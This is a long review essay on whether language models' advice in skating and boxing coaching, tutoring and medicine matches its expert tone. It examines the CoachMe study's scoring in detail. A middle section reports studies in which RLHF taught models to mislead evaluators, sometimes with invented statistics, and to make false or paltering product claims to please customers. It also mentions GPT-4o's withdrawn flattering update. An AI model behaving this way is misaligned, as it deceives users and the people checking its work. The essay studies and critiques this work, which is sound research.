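# Expert Tone and Accurate Content in Advice from Language Models

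## What advice needs besides an expert tone

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Many people now ask them for advice they would once have sought from a coach, a teacher or a doctor. The answers usually read as if such a person had written them, but the advice may not be good. Researchers in several fields have tried to measure how well the content of these answers matches their expert tone.

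Advice can be correct but too general to help the person who receives it. *CoachMe* (Yeh, Su and colleagues, 2025), a study of software that writes instructions for skating and boxing videos, quotes "Try to keep your body straight while in the air" from weaker variants of its own system as an example of guidance that always applies. If a figure skater's right leg swung too far behind the left just before takeoff, a coach at the rink would notice and correct it. The quoted sentence would not tell the skater about the leg, and a coach could say the same thing to every other skater, including those who jump well.

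In *Generalizing Sports Feedback Generation by Watching Competitions and Reading Books*, Rai and Kovashka (2026) make a similar point by comparing two pieces of rock climbing feedback, "Your balance could be improved" and "Try planting your foot earlier to stay balanced". Both concern balance, and software that compares texts by meaning would rate them as similar, but only the second gives the climber something to do on the next attempt.

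Expert tone is the vocabulary, confidence, structure and manner that make a text read as if a specialist wrote it. Substantive accuracy requires advice to be true and to fit the particular case, and the skater's advice meets only the first requirement.

Rai and Kovashka grade two parts of fit, specificity and actionability. Specificity is how precisely the feedback describes what happened in this case, on a scale from 1 to 4. A remark that the climber needs more confidence earns a 1, and a remark that the climber hesitates before reaching for the higher hold earns a 2. Adding that the climber takes too short a step raises the grade to a 3. To earn a 4, the feedback must also explain the consequence, that the short step leaves the climber without the momentum needed to grab the hold. Actionability is how directly the recipient can carry out the advice, on a scale from 1 to 3. "Your form is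 poor" earns a 1, "Your arm bent too much" a 2, and an instruction to keep the arm straight until the follow-through begins a 3. Neither scale measures truth, so a detailed, practicable correction of a fault that the climber does not have could score at the top of both.

According to a model by the education researchers Hattie and Timperley, effective feedback answers three questions: where am I going, how am I going, and where to next? *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) applies this model to a statistics course. The advice "Try to keep your body straight" loosely states a goal, but it includes nothing about how this jump went, so it can hardly include the next step.

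### Four failures that a good tone can hide

Advice in a fluent, professional voice can be generic, unrelated to the case, or false, or it can leave out what matters most. Each of these failures needs a separate check, because someone looking for one can easily miss the others.

Generic advice is what an adviser would give unchanged to most people, whatever their case. The skater's sentence is a clear example, and it would pass a fact-check. Advice is generic if it would suit the next ten skaters equally well. To say what the advice should have been, somebody also has to watch the jump and decide which fault mattered. How much harm generic advice does depends on who receives it. According to *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), a study of tutoring software, a generic explanation leaves students to work out which parts apply to them, and novices may struggle to do so. The study adds that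 if practice has prepared students to find what they need in a generic explanation, a personal one may add little.

Advice can also fit a different case from the one at hand. One of Rai and Kovashka's videos shows a climber getting excess chalk off their hands. A model trained on basketball and soccer feedback responded with comments on a shooter's hand position and the path of the ball. These comments may be sound basketball advice, but a checker with the video could catch the mistake without any coaching skill. Similarly, no expertise is needed to catch a mistake that Herklotz and colleagues describe, in which GPT-4's feedback on an exam question about a table of dog and cat owners mentioned birds and fishes. Other mismatches take expertise to notice. Yeh and colleagues mention instructions for a toe loop when the skater had performed an Axel, a mistake that a layperson who cannot tell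 the two jumps apart would miss.

Recognizing false advice requires knowledge of the subject. For *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), Draelos, Afreen and colleagues had physicians review chatbot answers from late 2024. One chatbot, asked whether a mother with herpes can breastfeed, replied that she could express milk from the affected breast and feed it to the baby. The milk could infect the child, and herpes is often fatal in infants. The answer was on topic and easy to act on, and nothing in its wording would have warned the mother that it was unsafe.

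Some errors are easy to spot. Herklotz and colleagues describe students who correctly answered 0.3021 euros and were told that the right figure was 30 cents. Most students would see that something had gone wrong and lose only time and patience. A well-phrased but mistaken explanation of a statistical concept is worse, because a first-year student has no reason to doubt it and may repeat the mistake in later work.

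An answer may also leave out the most important information even if everything it says is true. Draelos and colleagues give the example of a parent who asks a chatbot what to do about a suicidal child. The chatbot advised the parent to ask the child directly, and without judgment, about suicidal thoughts or plans, but it did not recommend the emergency room if the child said yes. A reader who checks only the sentences in the answer will miss this omission. To catch it, the reader needs a list of what a safe reply must include, preferably one that experts wrote before they saw the answer.

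Medicine has names for this distinction. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, a test of medical advice from AI systems, speak of an error of commission when an answer recommends something inappropriate, and of an error of omission when it leaves out something appropriate. Omission is the harder of the two to notice, they argue, since a trusted answer looks the same whether or not it is complete. Two measures keep the errors apart:

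- Precision is the share of an answer's recommendations that are appropriate.
- Recall is the share of the appropriate recommendations that the answer contains.

Wu and colleagues give the simplified example of an uncomplicated urinary tract infection, for which a good plan might consist of a urine test, a standard antibiotic and advice on when to come back. An answer with only the test and the antibiotic has a precision of 2/2 and a recall of 2/3. If it adds an unnecessary scan, precision falls to 2/3 and recall stays at 2/3. They also weight each error by how badly it could hurt the patient, so a missing emergency referral counts more than a missing leaflet.

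The weighting matters because a longer answer is not necessarily more complete. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) argues that a student will sometimes do better with a tutor who picks out the most fundamental conceptual problem than with one who lists every slip. An omission is a failure only if the missing point was important, and somebody has to judge that in each case.

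The four failures overlap, and several of them can start when the chatbot doesn't ask a question it needs to ask. Draelos and colleagues use a separate label for answers that omit a necessary question about the patient's history. A woman asks about "period bleeding", for instance, and the chatbot assumes that she is young and menstruating. If she has already gone through menopause, the bleeding means something else, and advice that would suit most women who type those words is wrong for her.

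### How models produce advice and how researchers check it

A language model is a very large set of numbers that determine how likely each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) is to follow any stretch of text. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous amount of text and keep adjusting the numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. To write an answer, the model selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats.

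A pretrained model can continue any text but is not yet a good adviser, so developers train it further. They give it examples of good answers to imitate and adjust it towards answers that score well with human raters, other models, or software that can check a result. Further training can also specialize a model in one field. For example, Rai and Kovashka train theirs on experts' comments about basketball and soccer drills, on competition commentary and on a climbing manual.

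Researchers need a standard for judging the resulting advice. One option is reference advice, which is what a human expert said about the same case, such as the instruction a skating coach wrote after watching the same jump. If the coach calls a follow-through too short and the model recommends a longer one, they are making the same correction, but a program that counts shared words will give the model a low score. Two good coaches may also pick different faults in one jump, so advice that differs from the reference is not necessarily bad.

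A rubric is a list of criteria, often with weights, against which somebody scores an answer. *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of language models in second-language teaching, has one for feedback to learners:

| What the feedback should do | Points |
|---|---|
| Include explanations, models or hints that the learner can use | 8 |
| Point to or provide activities for improvement | 7 |
| Mention at least one positive aspect of the performance | 6 |
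| Estimate the likely causes of the error | 5 |
| Keep to the areas most important for this learner and goal | 5 |
| Explain the choice of priorities when this seems helpful | 4 |

Teachers would recognise this list as good practice, but an answer that wrongly estimates the cause of an error might still earn the five points, depending on how strictly the scorer reads the criterion. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) gives more explicit criteria for a strong tutor's reply. Factual correctness comes first, "Nice try" does not count as identifying a mistake, and the tutor must not invent errors in a correct solution.

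An indicator is one element that experts say good advice should contain, such as the error, its timing or the way to correct it. Indicator coverage is the share of answers that mention a given indicator, correctly or not. Graded quality is a score, from an expert or a model, for how good or correct the content is. For example, an answer that attributes an error to the wrong leg still adds to the coverage of body parts, but it should receive a low grade.

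Since expert time is expensive, researchers leave much of the scoring to model judges, which are language models prompted to score or compare texts in place of human raters. What a judge can detect depends on the information it receives. One of Yeh and colleagues' prompts tells the judge to return a 1 if an instruction clearly mentions body parts and a 0 if it does not. The prompt contains the instruction but no description of the jump, so the judge cannot determine whether the skater's problem lay in that part of the body. Wu and colleagues give their judge more information. For each medical case, it receives a list of possible actions that specialists have already rated for benefit and harm, and it identifies which of them the answer recommends, so the medical judgment comes from the specialists.

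### When a good tone indicates good content

A human adviser's tone tells you something about what they know. People mostly pick up the vocabulary of cardiology or statistics over years of learning the subject, and those who have only the vocabulary tend to slip up under questioning. A language model can produce the vocabulary of any field on request, so readers need some other reason to believe that it knows the subject. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) raises the concern that learners may treat fluency as a sign that an answer is correct. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* adds that feedback should not be authoritative when the system has no reason to be sure.

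An expert tone can be useful and isn't always deceptive. According to later work by Hattie that Herklotz and colleagues cite, students use feedback only if they can understand it and think it worth the effort, so a correct remark in prose that is hard to read may help nobody. A model that can sound like a cardiologist may also well have learned a good deal of cardiology in the process. When does a good tone indicate good content, and how could a reader tell?

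One kind of evidence is how developers train models, which gives some reason to expect an expert tone to come more easily than accurate content. In sports coaching, researchers have counted the indicators in models' instructions and graded the same instructions for quality. Experts in education have compared models' feedback on student work and teaching with people's feedback, and doctors and tutors have written checklists for scoring answers in their own fields. All these scores depend on who assigns them, so it matters whether human and model judges can separate style from content. Other experiments measure how much confidence ordinary readers place in a fluent answer and how well they tell right answers from wrong ones. The most direct evidence comes from trials in which people act on the advice and researchers record what happens to their learning, decisions or business.

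## Why models learn the tone more easily than the content

Post-training, the training that follows pretraining, usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers. It continues with training that rewards answers for winning approval. Both steps teach an expert tone more easily than accurate content. When a model lacks the facts of a case, generic advice is also often the safest answer it can give.

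### Every example teaches the tone

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 1,000 good answers, each to a different question. Nearly all of the answers will be polite, confident and well organised, so the model gets about 1,000 examples of that tone. The right dose of an antibiotic may appear in only one answer, and learning it doesn't help the model answer a question about figure skating.

*LIMA* (2023) deliberately paired 1,000 varied prompts with responses in a single helpful style. It proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with people.

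Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked for this effect token by token in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They took answers from a fine-tuned model and checked how highly its untuned version ranked each token, given the text before it. Across 1,000 examples, the untuned version ranked the same token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Here" and "Thank". In an answer about a dog breed, most of the informative words, including "Chihuahua" and the dog's weight and length, were the untuned model's first choice.

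These percentages make post-training look a little more superficial than it is. The untuned model was continuing an answer the tuned model had begun, and a single changed token can matter a great deal if it is the name of a drug. Still, a few words of style seem to have a large effect. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a large untuned model wrote most of each answer, and a much smaller tuned model supplied a single word wherever the large model's prediction was uncertain. Those words were enough to bring the large model's output into the narrow range typical of tuned models.

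In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when weak models imitate a stronger one. They fine-tuned small models, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), on ChatGPT's answers to all kinds of questions. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. The workers rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

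The same models did badly on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31:

| Fine-tuning data | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| ChatGPT's answers on all kinds of topics | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's answers to questions like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

Broad imitation lowered the scores. Format may explain part of the drop, since the test rewards an exact match with a short answer and the models had learned to answer conversationally. But there was no sign that they had acquired ChatGPT's knowledge.

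The imitation models copied ChatGPT's style almost completely. GPT-4, acting as a judge, found an authoritative tone in 57% of the untuned model's answers and in 98% to 99% of the imitation models' answers. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned model also did so 13% of the time and the best imitation model 81%, close to the 83% for ChatGPT when asked a second time. In one example, both ChatGPT and an imitation model explained the difference between two machine learning methods with an overview, a list and a closing summary. ChatGPT's explanation was mostly correct, but every point in the imitation model's was wrong.

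Gudibande and colleagues found that their models had already learned the tone after 20 million tokens of imitation data. As they increased the amount to 150 million tokens, raters' scores levelled off and benchmark scores stayed flat or fell. They also warn that imitating a better-informed model can teach a weaker one to guess, because it learns to give confident answers without the knowledge behind them.

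The last row of the table shows that imitation can teach content if the examples cover the relevant material. Only about 6,000 examples in the style of the test brought the larger model close to ChatGPT. A developer can provide such examples for facts about Wikipedia topics, but not for the jump a skater will make tomorrow.

These models are long out of date, but newer ones also take on a distinct style in post-training. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared continuations of similar length that models wrote from the openings of essays, news articles and other human texts. The best detector of AI writing flagged 98.5% of the continuations by post-trained models and 9.2% of those by their untuned versions. The researchers then averaged each model's internal activity while it wrote, subtracted the untuned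 version's average from the tuned one's, and removed the resulting component from the tuned model as it wrote. Detection fell by 73 to 98 percentage points in 8 of 11 models, although two others barely changed. This suggests that one simple internal feature accounts for much of the style in most of these models. A detector measures only how recognisable the writing is, but the polish and regular structure it picks up are also part of an expert tone.

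Most of this change may come from imitation. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two families of small models through post-training and had every version write short stories. They measured how predictable the stories were by the probability an unrelated model assigned to each token. After fine-tuning, the stories were 9% less surprising per token in one family and 25% less in the other. Later training on preferences between answers made the stories more predictable to the family's own final model, but not to the unrelated one. The study tested fiction rather than advice, but it suggests that the main effect of preference training is something other than making text more predictable in general.

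### Approval rewards what raters can see

The best-known way to train on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare or score answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their judgments, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward therefore reflects what the raters noticed. A rater can see in seconds that an answer is clear and courteous, but checking whether it is right may take an hour or require a video that the rater does not have. Raters also tend to favour assertive text, and those in a hurry may rely on superficial features, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns.

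*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared human approval of a model's answers with their correctness, before and after RLHF. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The researchers used two different rewards for this task, and 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer with the story in front of them. In another task, the model wrote a program. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run the code.

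| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward from general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, reward from ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three, but the trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. Before RLHF, a model might argue first for one answer and then for the other, which revealed the error. After RLHF, its arguments were consistent, and any evidence it invented looked convincing. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up.

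The study has a serious flaw. Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) and found that the training had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model was not given the stories, so it could only score arguments on whether they sounded right. Wen and colleagues defended these limits as realistic, since human raters often lack time and information too, but their paper does not mention the limits.

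Fluri and colleagues then repeated the first of the three experiments with a newer model, prompted it to reason step by step, and gave both it and the reward model the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human ratings or the other two experiments, although they found that about a third of the problems in the programming task were also cut off. The original results are therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but they show that it can do so when neither the model nor the source of its reward has access to the facts.

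A model can also have the facts and stop reporting them. In Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, the title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. The researchers placed a small model in a simulated shop, where a customer asked about a feature of a product. The model's information said that the product had the feature, said that it lacked it, or left the matter open. Liang and colleagues compared the model's claims before and after RLHF aimed at the customer's immediate satisfaction:

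- When the information left the matter open, the model claimed that the product had the feature 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% afterwards. The share of answers that treated the matter as unknown fell from 62.3% to 9.7%.
- When the product lacked the feature, the share of false claims that it had it rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

To test whether the training had confused the model about the products, the researchers asked it multiple-choice questions and used the probabilities it gave to the options as a measure of its beliefs. They then calculated a "Bullshit Index", which is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between those beliefs and the model's claims. An index of 0 means that the claims depend closely on the beliefs, and 1 means that they are unrelated. The index rose by 0.285 after training. The training had mainly weakened the link between the model's beliefs and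 its claims, and had changed the beliefs themselves less.

Customers were happier, and more than 80% of responses earned the top satisfaction rating, but some customers chose worse products. Liang and colleagues estimated how much different kinds of misleading language harmed the buyer. Empty rhetoric, meaning fluent wording with no substance, had no measurable effect. After training, the most harmful kind was paltering, which means using true statements to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns while omitting its risks. The estimated harm from paltering nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's scale of benefit to the buyer. A model judge labeled the kinds of misleading language, and human raters agreed poorly with one another about them, so these labels are less reliable than the results on feature claims, which the researchers could check against the product data.

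Whether approval improves content depends on whether the rater can check it. A customer who has not yet opened the box cannot, and neither can someone who reads skating advice without seeing the jump. But raters do reject errors that they notice, and in the corrected story experiment a reward model trained on people's preferences raised accuracy by 23 points. *The Polite Liar* (2025) therefore overstates the case when it argues that human preference signals capture fluency, helpfulness and tone, none of which encodes truth.

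Commercial products have had this problem too. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable (*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026).

### Without the facts of the case, generic advice is safe

The shortened stories also show that a model can learn to sound convincing even when most of the story it needs to answer correctly is missing. According to the ICLR Blogposts critique, the model in the story task already chose answer B 88.5% of the time after the imitation step. After RLHF, it chose B about 98% of the time and argued for it persuasively, whatever the question, much like someone giving generic advice.

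Such advice gives little information about a particular case. In a made-up example, a skater falls because of one of eight equally likely faults. In information theory, one bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities, so a correct diagnosis, which narrows eight faults to one, carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the coach says only that the problem was in the takeoff, where two of the eight faults occur, the remark carries 2 bits. "Keep your body straight", said to every skater, carries 0 bits because it leaves all eight faults equally likely, and a more expert tone doesn't change that. The sentence might still help a beginner who has never heard it, but it wouldn't tell them anything about their own jump.

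A model may learn to give the advice with 0 bits because of how its answers are scored. A second made-up example compares two ways of scoring them. In it, generic advice is unobjectionable 9 times in 10, and a specific guess at the fault is right 3 times in 10. If an unobjectionable answer earns 1 point and a wrong guess counts as objectionable, generic advice averages 0.9 points and a specific guess averages 0.3.

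Now suppose that the scorer knows the true fault. A correct diagnosis earns 5 points, a wrong one loses 1, and a sound generality earns 0.5. The averages become:

- Specific guess: 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8
- Generic advice: 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45

The specific guess now scores higher, although it is wrong more often than not. A rater who has not seen the jump can do little more than apply the first rule, but a coach who watched it can apply something like the second. Training on that coach's scores would reward a model for being specific.

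The result depends on the penalty for a mistake. If a wrong diagnosis loses 2 points instead of 1, the specific guess averages only 0.1 and generic advice scores higher again. A wrong correction on the ice may waste an afternoon, but wrong advice in medicine can do much more damage, so cautious, general advice is sometimes better.

The better policy also depends on how much the adviser can see. Under the second rule, a guess has to be right about 24% of the time to beat the generality. A model that knows nothing about the jump can only pick one of the eight faults at random, so it is right 12.5% of the time and averages −0.25 points. Staying general is then better under both rules. Asking the skater what happened would be better still, but neither rule gives points for a question.

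Training may push towards conventional answers even when all the options are sound. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, studied 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had scored as equally correct. The raters tended to find the more typical response more helpful, where "typical" means that an untuned model gives its wording a higher probability. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias, and they add it to the reward:

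reward = true usefulness + α × log(probability under the untuned model)

The strength of the bias, α, was estimated at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the untuned model used. RLHF also includes a penalty, β, for moving too far from the original model. If several answers are equally useful, the best policy under this reward makes the most common one even more likely. It raises each answer's original probability to the power 1 + α/β, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If α equals β, for instance, the power is 2, and three equally useful answers that started at 60%, 30% and 10% would end up at about 78%, 20% and 2%.

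This does not prove that approval training makes advice generic. Zhang and colleagues did not study advice on individual cases, and typical wording can still express a precise diagnosis. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can make outputs either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data, though it notes that preference training has tended to reduce variety. But a rater who does not know the facts of a case may well find a personal diagnosis and a platitude equally useful, and a small bias towards familiar text would then favour the platitude.

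### What should improve as models do

If tone comes sooner than knowledge, better models should narrow the gap. Gudibande and colleagues saw this in 2023, when larger base models improved both benchmark scores and raters' verdicts, while more imitation data improved neither. Post-training can also teach more than style. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) cites evidence that performance keeps rising with more post-training data, and concludes that reasoning ability is less superficial than earlier work on style had suggested. Rai and Kovashka's gains from coaching manuals suggest that specialised material can help as well. A current model that sounds like a cardiologist is therefore more likely than the 2023 imitation models to have matching knowledge.

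The effect of approval is harder to predict, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes but those that remain may be harder for a rater to spot. Better checking is a more dependable remedy. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for being correct rather than looking correct, its accuracy improved and its wrong answers misled people far less often. Liang and colleagues propose simulating the outcome of an interaction before anyone rates it, so that the rater learns whether the product had the feature, and report that this greatly reduces the problem. In fields where software or an expert can check the answer, training can reward content directly, and the bias towards tone should shrink.

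General ability cannot replace missing facts. Even a model with complete knowledge of skating cannot identify which of eight faults caused a fall it was not shown. In a small test of this, Fluri and colleagues gave their newer model the shortened stories again, and again withheld the text from the reward model. The newer model learned to do little better than chance, compared with 72% when it was given the full stories.

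A stronger model can make better use of a video or a medical history, and it may notice sooner when it needs to ask a question, but someone still has to supply the answer. The gap between tone and content should therefore close sooner on questions that contain everything an expert would need than on those where the expert would have to watch a jump or examine a patient.

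## Counting indicators and grading quality in sports coaching

A coach's correction depends on what the athlete has just done, so sports is a good field for testing whether a model's advice fits the facts of a case or only sounds expert. Yeh and colleagues scored models' instructions to skaters and boxers by counting the indicators each instruction mentioned and by grading how well it agreed with a coach's instruction for the same video. GPT-4o and LLaMA, two general-purpose models, mentioned the indicators often but received low grades. The researchers concluded that these models are good at imitating a coach's tone but that their content is inaccurate. The grades are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they seem, though it may well be true, and coaches who watched the videos saw a smaller gap.

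### Two scores for one instruction

The skating videos show Axels, Lutzes and Loops. One coach marked the errors in each video and wrote an instruction for each error. The boxing videos show beginners throwing a jab or a cross, and three coaches commented on every video. Yeh and colleagues set aside 40 skating videos and 41 boxing videos for testing and used the rest to train their own system, CoachMe. The coach's marks divide the 40 skating videos into 64 clips.

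They took their six indicators from research on how professional athletes learn. Three of them define the problem, and the other three offer a solution:

| Indicator | What the instruction should mention | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A mistake in the movement | The skater is off balance |
| Timing | When the mistake happens or when to act | During takeoff |
| Body part | The part of the body involved | The left knee drops |
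| Cause | How the mistake affects the performance | Poor foot placement makes the skater unstable |
| Method | How to correct the mistake | Lift the right leg higher |
| Coordination | How parts of the body work together | Keep hips and shoulders aligned in the rotation |

A model judge, Anthropic's Claude, checked each instruction for one indicator at a time and scored it 1 if the indicator was present or 0 if it was absent. If 30 of 40 instructions score 1 for mentioning a body part, the coverage of body parts is 75%.

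The researchers graded quality with G-Eval, a method in which a prompt gives a model judge a criterion, a list of steps and a scale. They graded consistency on a scale from 1 to 5. The judge read the coach's instruction and then the model's, which the prompt presented as a rephrasing of the coach's. A fully consistent version could contain only statements that follow logically from the original.

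Most GPT-4o and LLaMA instructions that mentioned an indicator scored 1 or 2. GPT-4o averaged 1.39 in both sports. CoachMe averaged 1.83 in skating and 2.20 in boxing, which the researchers describe as improvements of 31.6% and 58.3%. Percentages are hard to interpret on a scale that starts at 1. CoachMe led by 0.44 points in skating and 0.81 points in boxing, and the largest possible lead was 4 points.

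### How a reference video supplies facts

CoachMe does not have to know from general reading what a good Axel looks like. It receives a reference video, which shows the same movement done well, and works in three steps:

1. It lines up the learner's video with the reference, so that it compares one takeoff with the other.
2. It estimates the positions of 22 joints in every frame, turns both movements into numerical descriptions and subtracts one from the other.
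3. It passes the learner's movement and the difference to a language model, which writes the instruction.

If the learner's right leg swings wider than the reference skater's, the language model receives information about the difference before it starts writing. That model, T5, has 223 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so CoachMe's lead over GPT-4o is unlikely to come from greater general knowledge.

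The reference video explains only part of CoachMe's lead over GPT-4o. Without the video, CoachMe's grade fell from 2.20 to 1.85 in boxing. In a skating comparison where both versions received the clips the coach had marked, it fell from 1.73 to 1.53. Both lower grades are still above GPT-4o's 1.39. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from CoachMe's training on instructions by the same coaches.

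Coaches also compared CoachMe with the version that had no reference, and with one that took the difference from the raw video instead of the joints. They chose full CoachMe as the best of the three for 48.4% of the skating clips, and the version without a reference for 28.2%. But they also chose full CoachMe as the worst for 36% of the clips, against 25% for the version without a reference. That version often gave general advice, such as keeping the body straight, which coaches seldom find very good or very bad. Specific diagnoses are more useful than such advice when they are right, but more obviously bad when they are wrong.

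### Why a low grade is hard to interpret

The judge that checked for indicators had no information about the jump and could give generic advice full marks. The prompts for timing and cause both give a 1 to an example instruction that tells the skater to "keep your posture straight and vertical during the initial stages of the jump". High coverage is therefore weak evidence that the content is good, for both CoachMe and GPT-4o.

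Covering more indicators does not always make an instruction better. A boxing coach told the researchers that mentioning timing errors is not useful when a clip shows a single punch, and that beginners do better with short instructions about one part of the body. The coaches' own boxing instructions rarely mention timing or coordination. An instruction with all six indicators would score perfectly on the checklist but might be too much for a beginner to use.

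The consistency grade has a different weakness, which is that it treats one coach's instruction as the only correct one. Suppose the coach wrote that the skater's right leg was too far behind the left at takeoff. Going by the wording of the prompt, three made-up instructions might fare as follows:

- "Bend your left knee more before you take off" should get a low grade, because nothing in the coach's sentence implies it. The skater may nevertheless need to bend that knee.
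- "Keep your right leg closer to your left, hold your arms in and look up" contains the coach's correction but also two statements that the coach did not make, so it should lose points even if both are sound.
- "Watch the position of your legs at takeoff" follows from what the coach wrote and could get a good grade, although it does not tell the skater what to change.

A grade of 1 may therefore mean that the advice was false, addressed a different fault, or included too much. GPT-4o and LLaMA tended to write longer and more complicated instructions than CoachMe, so their instructions had more places to differ from the coach's text.

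*FormCoach* (2025), a test of models on exercise form, separates some of these possibilities by using one prompt each for accuracy, actionability and invented faults. But under the prompt for invented faults, the judge must count a fault as invented if the expert did not mention it. If an expert mentions only the most important of three real faults, a model that names either of the others is counted as inventing a fault.

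Knowing how well one good coach agrees with another would help in interpreting CoachMe's 2.20. That score would look impressive if a second boxing coach's instruction earned only a 2.5 against the first coach's, but it would be far below a human coach's if the second coach earned a 4.5. The boxing data contain three coaches' instructions for each video, so researchers could measure this agreement.

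CoachMe also learned from the same coaches' writing which faults they tend to mention and how they word their corrections, an advantage that has little to do with seeing faults. This matters most in boxing, where the coaches often repeated themselves. Only 18.2% of the three-word sequences in their instructions were distinct, compared with 64.5% in skating. A system could do fairly well in boxing by learning the common corrections and guessing among them. Its advice would be generic but often right, because beginners make many of the same mistakes.

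Of the several settings tested, CoachMe got its best grades, 1.83 and 2.20, when it was given the whole aligned movement. When it also had to find the part of the video that contained the error, its grades were 1.55 in skating and 1.61 in boxing, where it scored below MiniCPM, another general-purpose model, at 1.89. Every average in the study is in the lower half of the scale, so the grades show at most that CoachMe agreed with these coaches somewhat better than most other models did, not that its advice was usually accurate.

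### A formula that mixes frequency with quality

Yeh and colleagues also asked which combinations of indicators make an instruction good. For each pair of indicators they calculated

p = (sum of the grades of all instructions that contain both indicators) / (5N)

where N is the total number of instructions and 5 is the highest possible grade. They report a p of 0.30 for error with method, 0.22 for error with coordination, and 0.07 for timing with body part. They infer that naming an error and giving a way to correct it contributes most to good advice, and that timing with a body part contributes little because it gives the athlete nothing to do.

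The formula cannot support this inference, because an instruction without both indicators adds nothing to the sum but still counts in N. If N = 10 and eight instructions contain both indicators and earn a 1 each, then p = 8/50 = 0.16. The result is the same if only two instructions contain both and earn a 4 each, so a reader cannot tell from p whether the model combines the indicators often but badly or seldom but well.

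The problem is easier to see after rewriting the formula:

p = (share of instructions that contain both) × (their average grade) / 5

For timing with body part, p = 0.07, so the share of instructions containing both indicators multiplied by their average grade is 0.35. No grade is below 1, so that share is at most 35%. The low value may only mean that the pair was uncommon. For error with method, the product is 1.5, so the average grade was a poor 1.5 if every instruction contained this pair and 3 if half of them did.

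Reporting the share and the average grade separately would solve this. Testing whether an indicator goes with better advice would also require comparing the grades of instructions with and without it. Even that would not show that adding the indicator improves an instruction, since models may mention timing mostly in the cases they handle best.

### What the coaches preferred

Coaches also rated the instructions themselves. They watched the video and read the instructions from GPT-4o, LLaMA and CoachMe, but did not see the reference advice. They could therefore approve of a valid correction that the original coach had not made. They called each instruction good, neutral or bad, and chose the best and the worst of the three. The table puts their verdicts next to the model judge's grades:

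| | GPT-4o | LLaMA | CoachMe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Skating** | | | |
| Average grade from the model judge | 1.39 | 1.31 | 1.83 |
| Coaches: good | 20.3% | 18.8% | 26.6% |
| Coaches: bad | 29.7% | 35.9% | 29.7% |
| Coaches: best of the three | 31.3% | 35.9% | 32.8% |
| **Boxing** | | | |
| Average grade from the model judge | 1.39 | 1.20 | 2.20 |
| Coaches: good | 46.3% | 51.2% | 56.0% |
| Coaches: bad | 36.6% | 24.4% | 22.0% |
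| Coaches: best of the three | 26.8% | 39.0% | 34.1% |

In skating, CoachMe received "good" ratings for 17 clips and GPT-4o for 13, a difference that could easily be chance. Both received the same number of "bad" ratings. The coaches chose LLaMA as the best slightly more often than CoachMe in both sports, although the model judge had given LLaMA the lowest grades of the three. CoachMe did better in boxing, where the coaches called fewer of its instructions bad and chose it as the worst for 22.0% of the videos, compared with 39.0% for each of the other two.

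Coaches may also be swayed by good writing, so their ratings are not conclusive. But unlike the model judge, they had seen the jump, and they found a smaller difference between CoachMe and the general-purpose models than the grades suggest.

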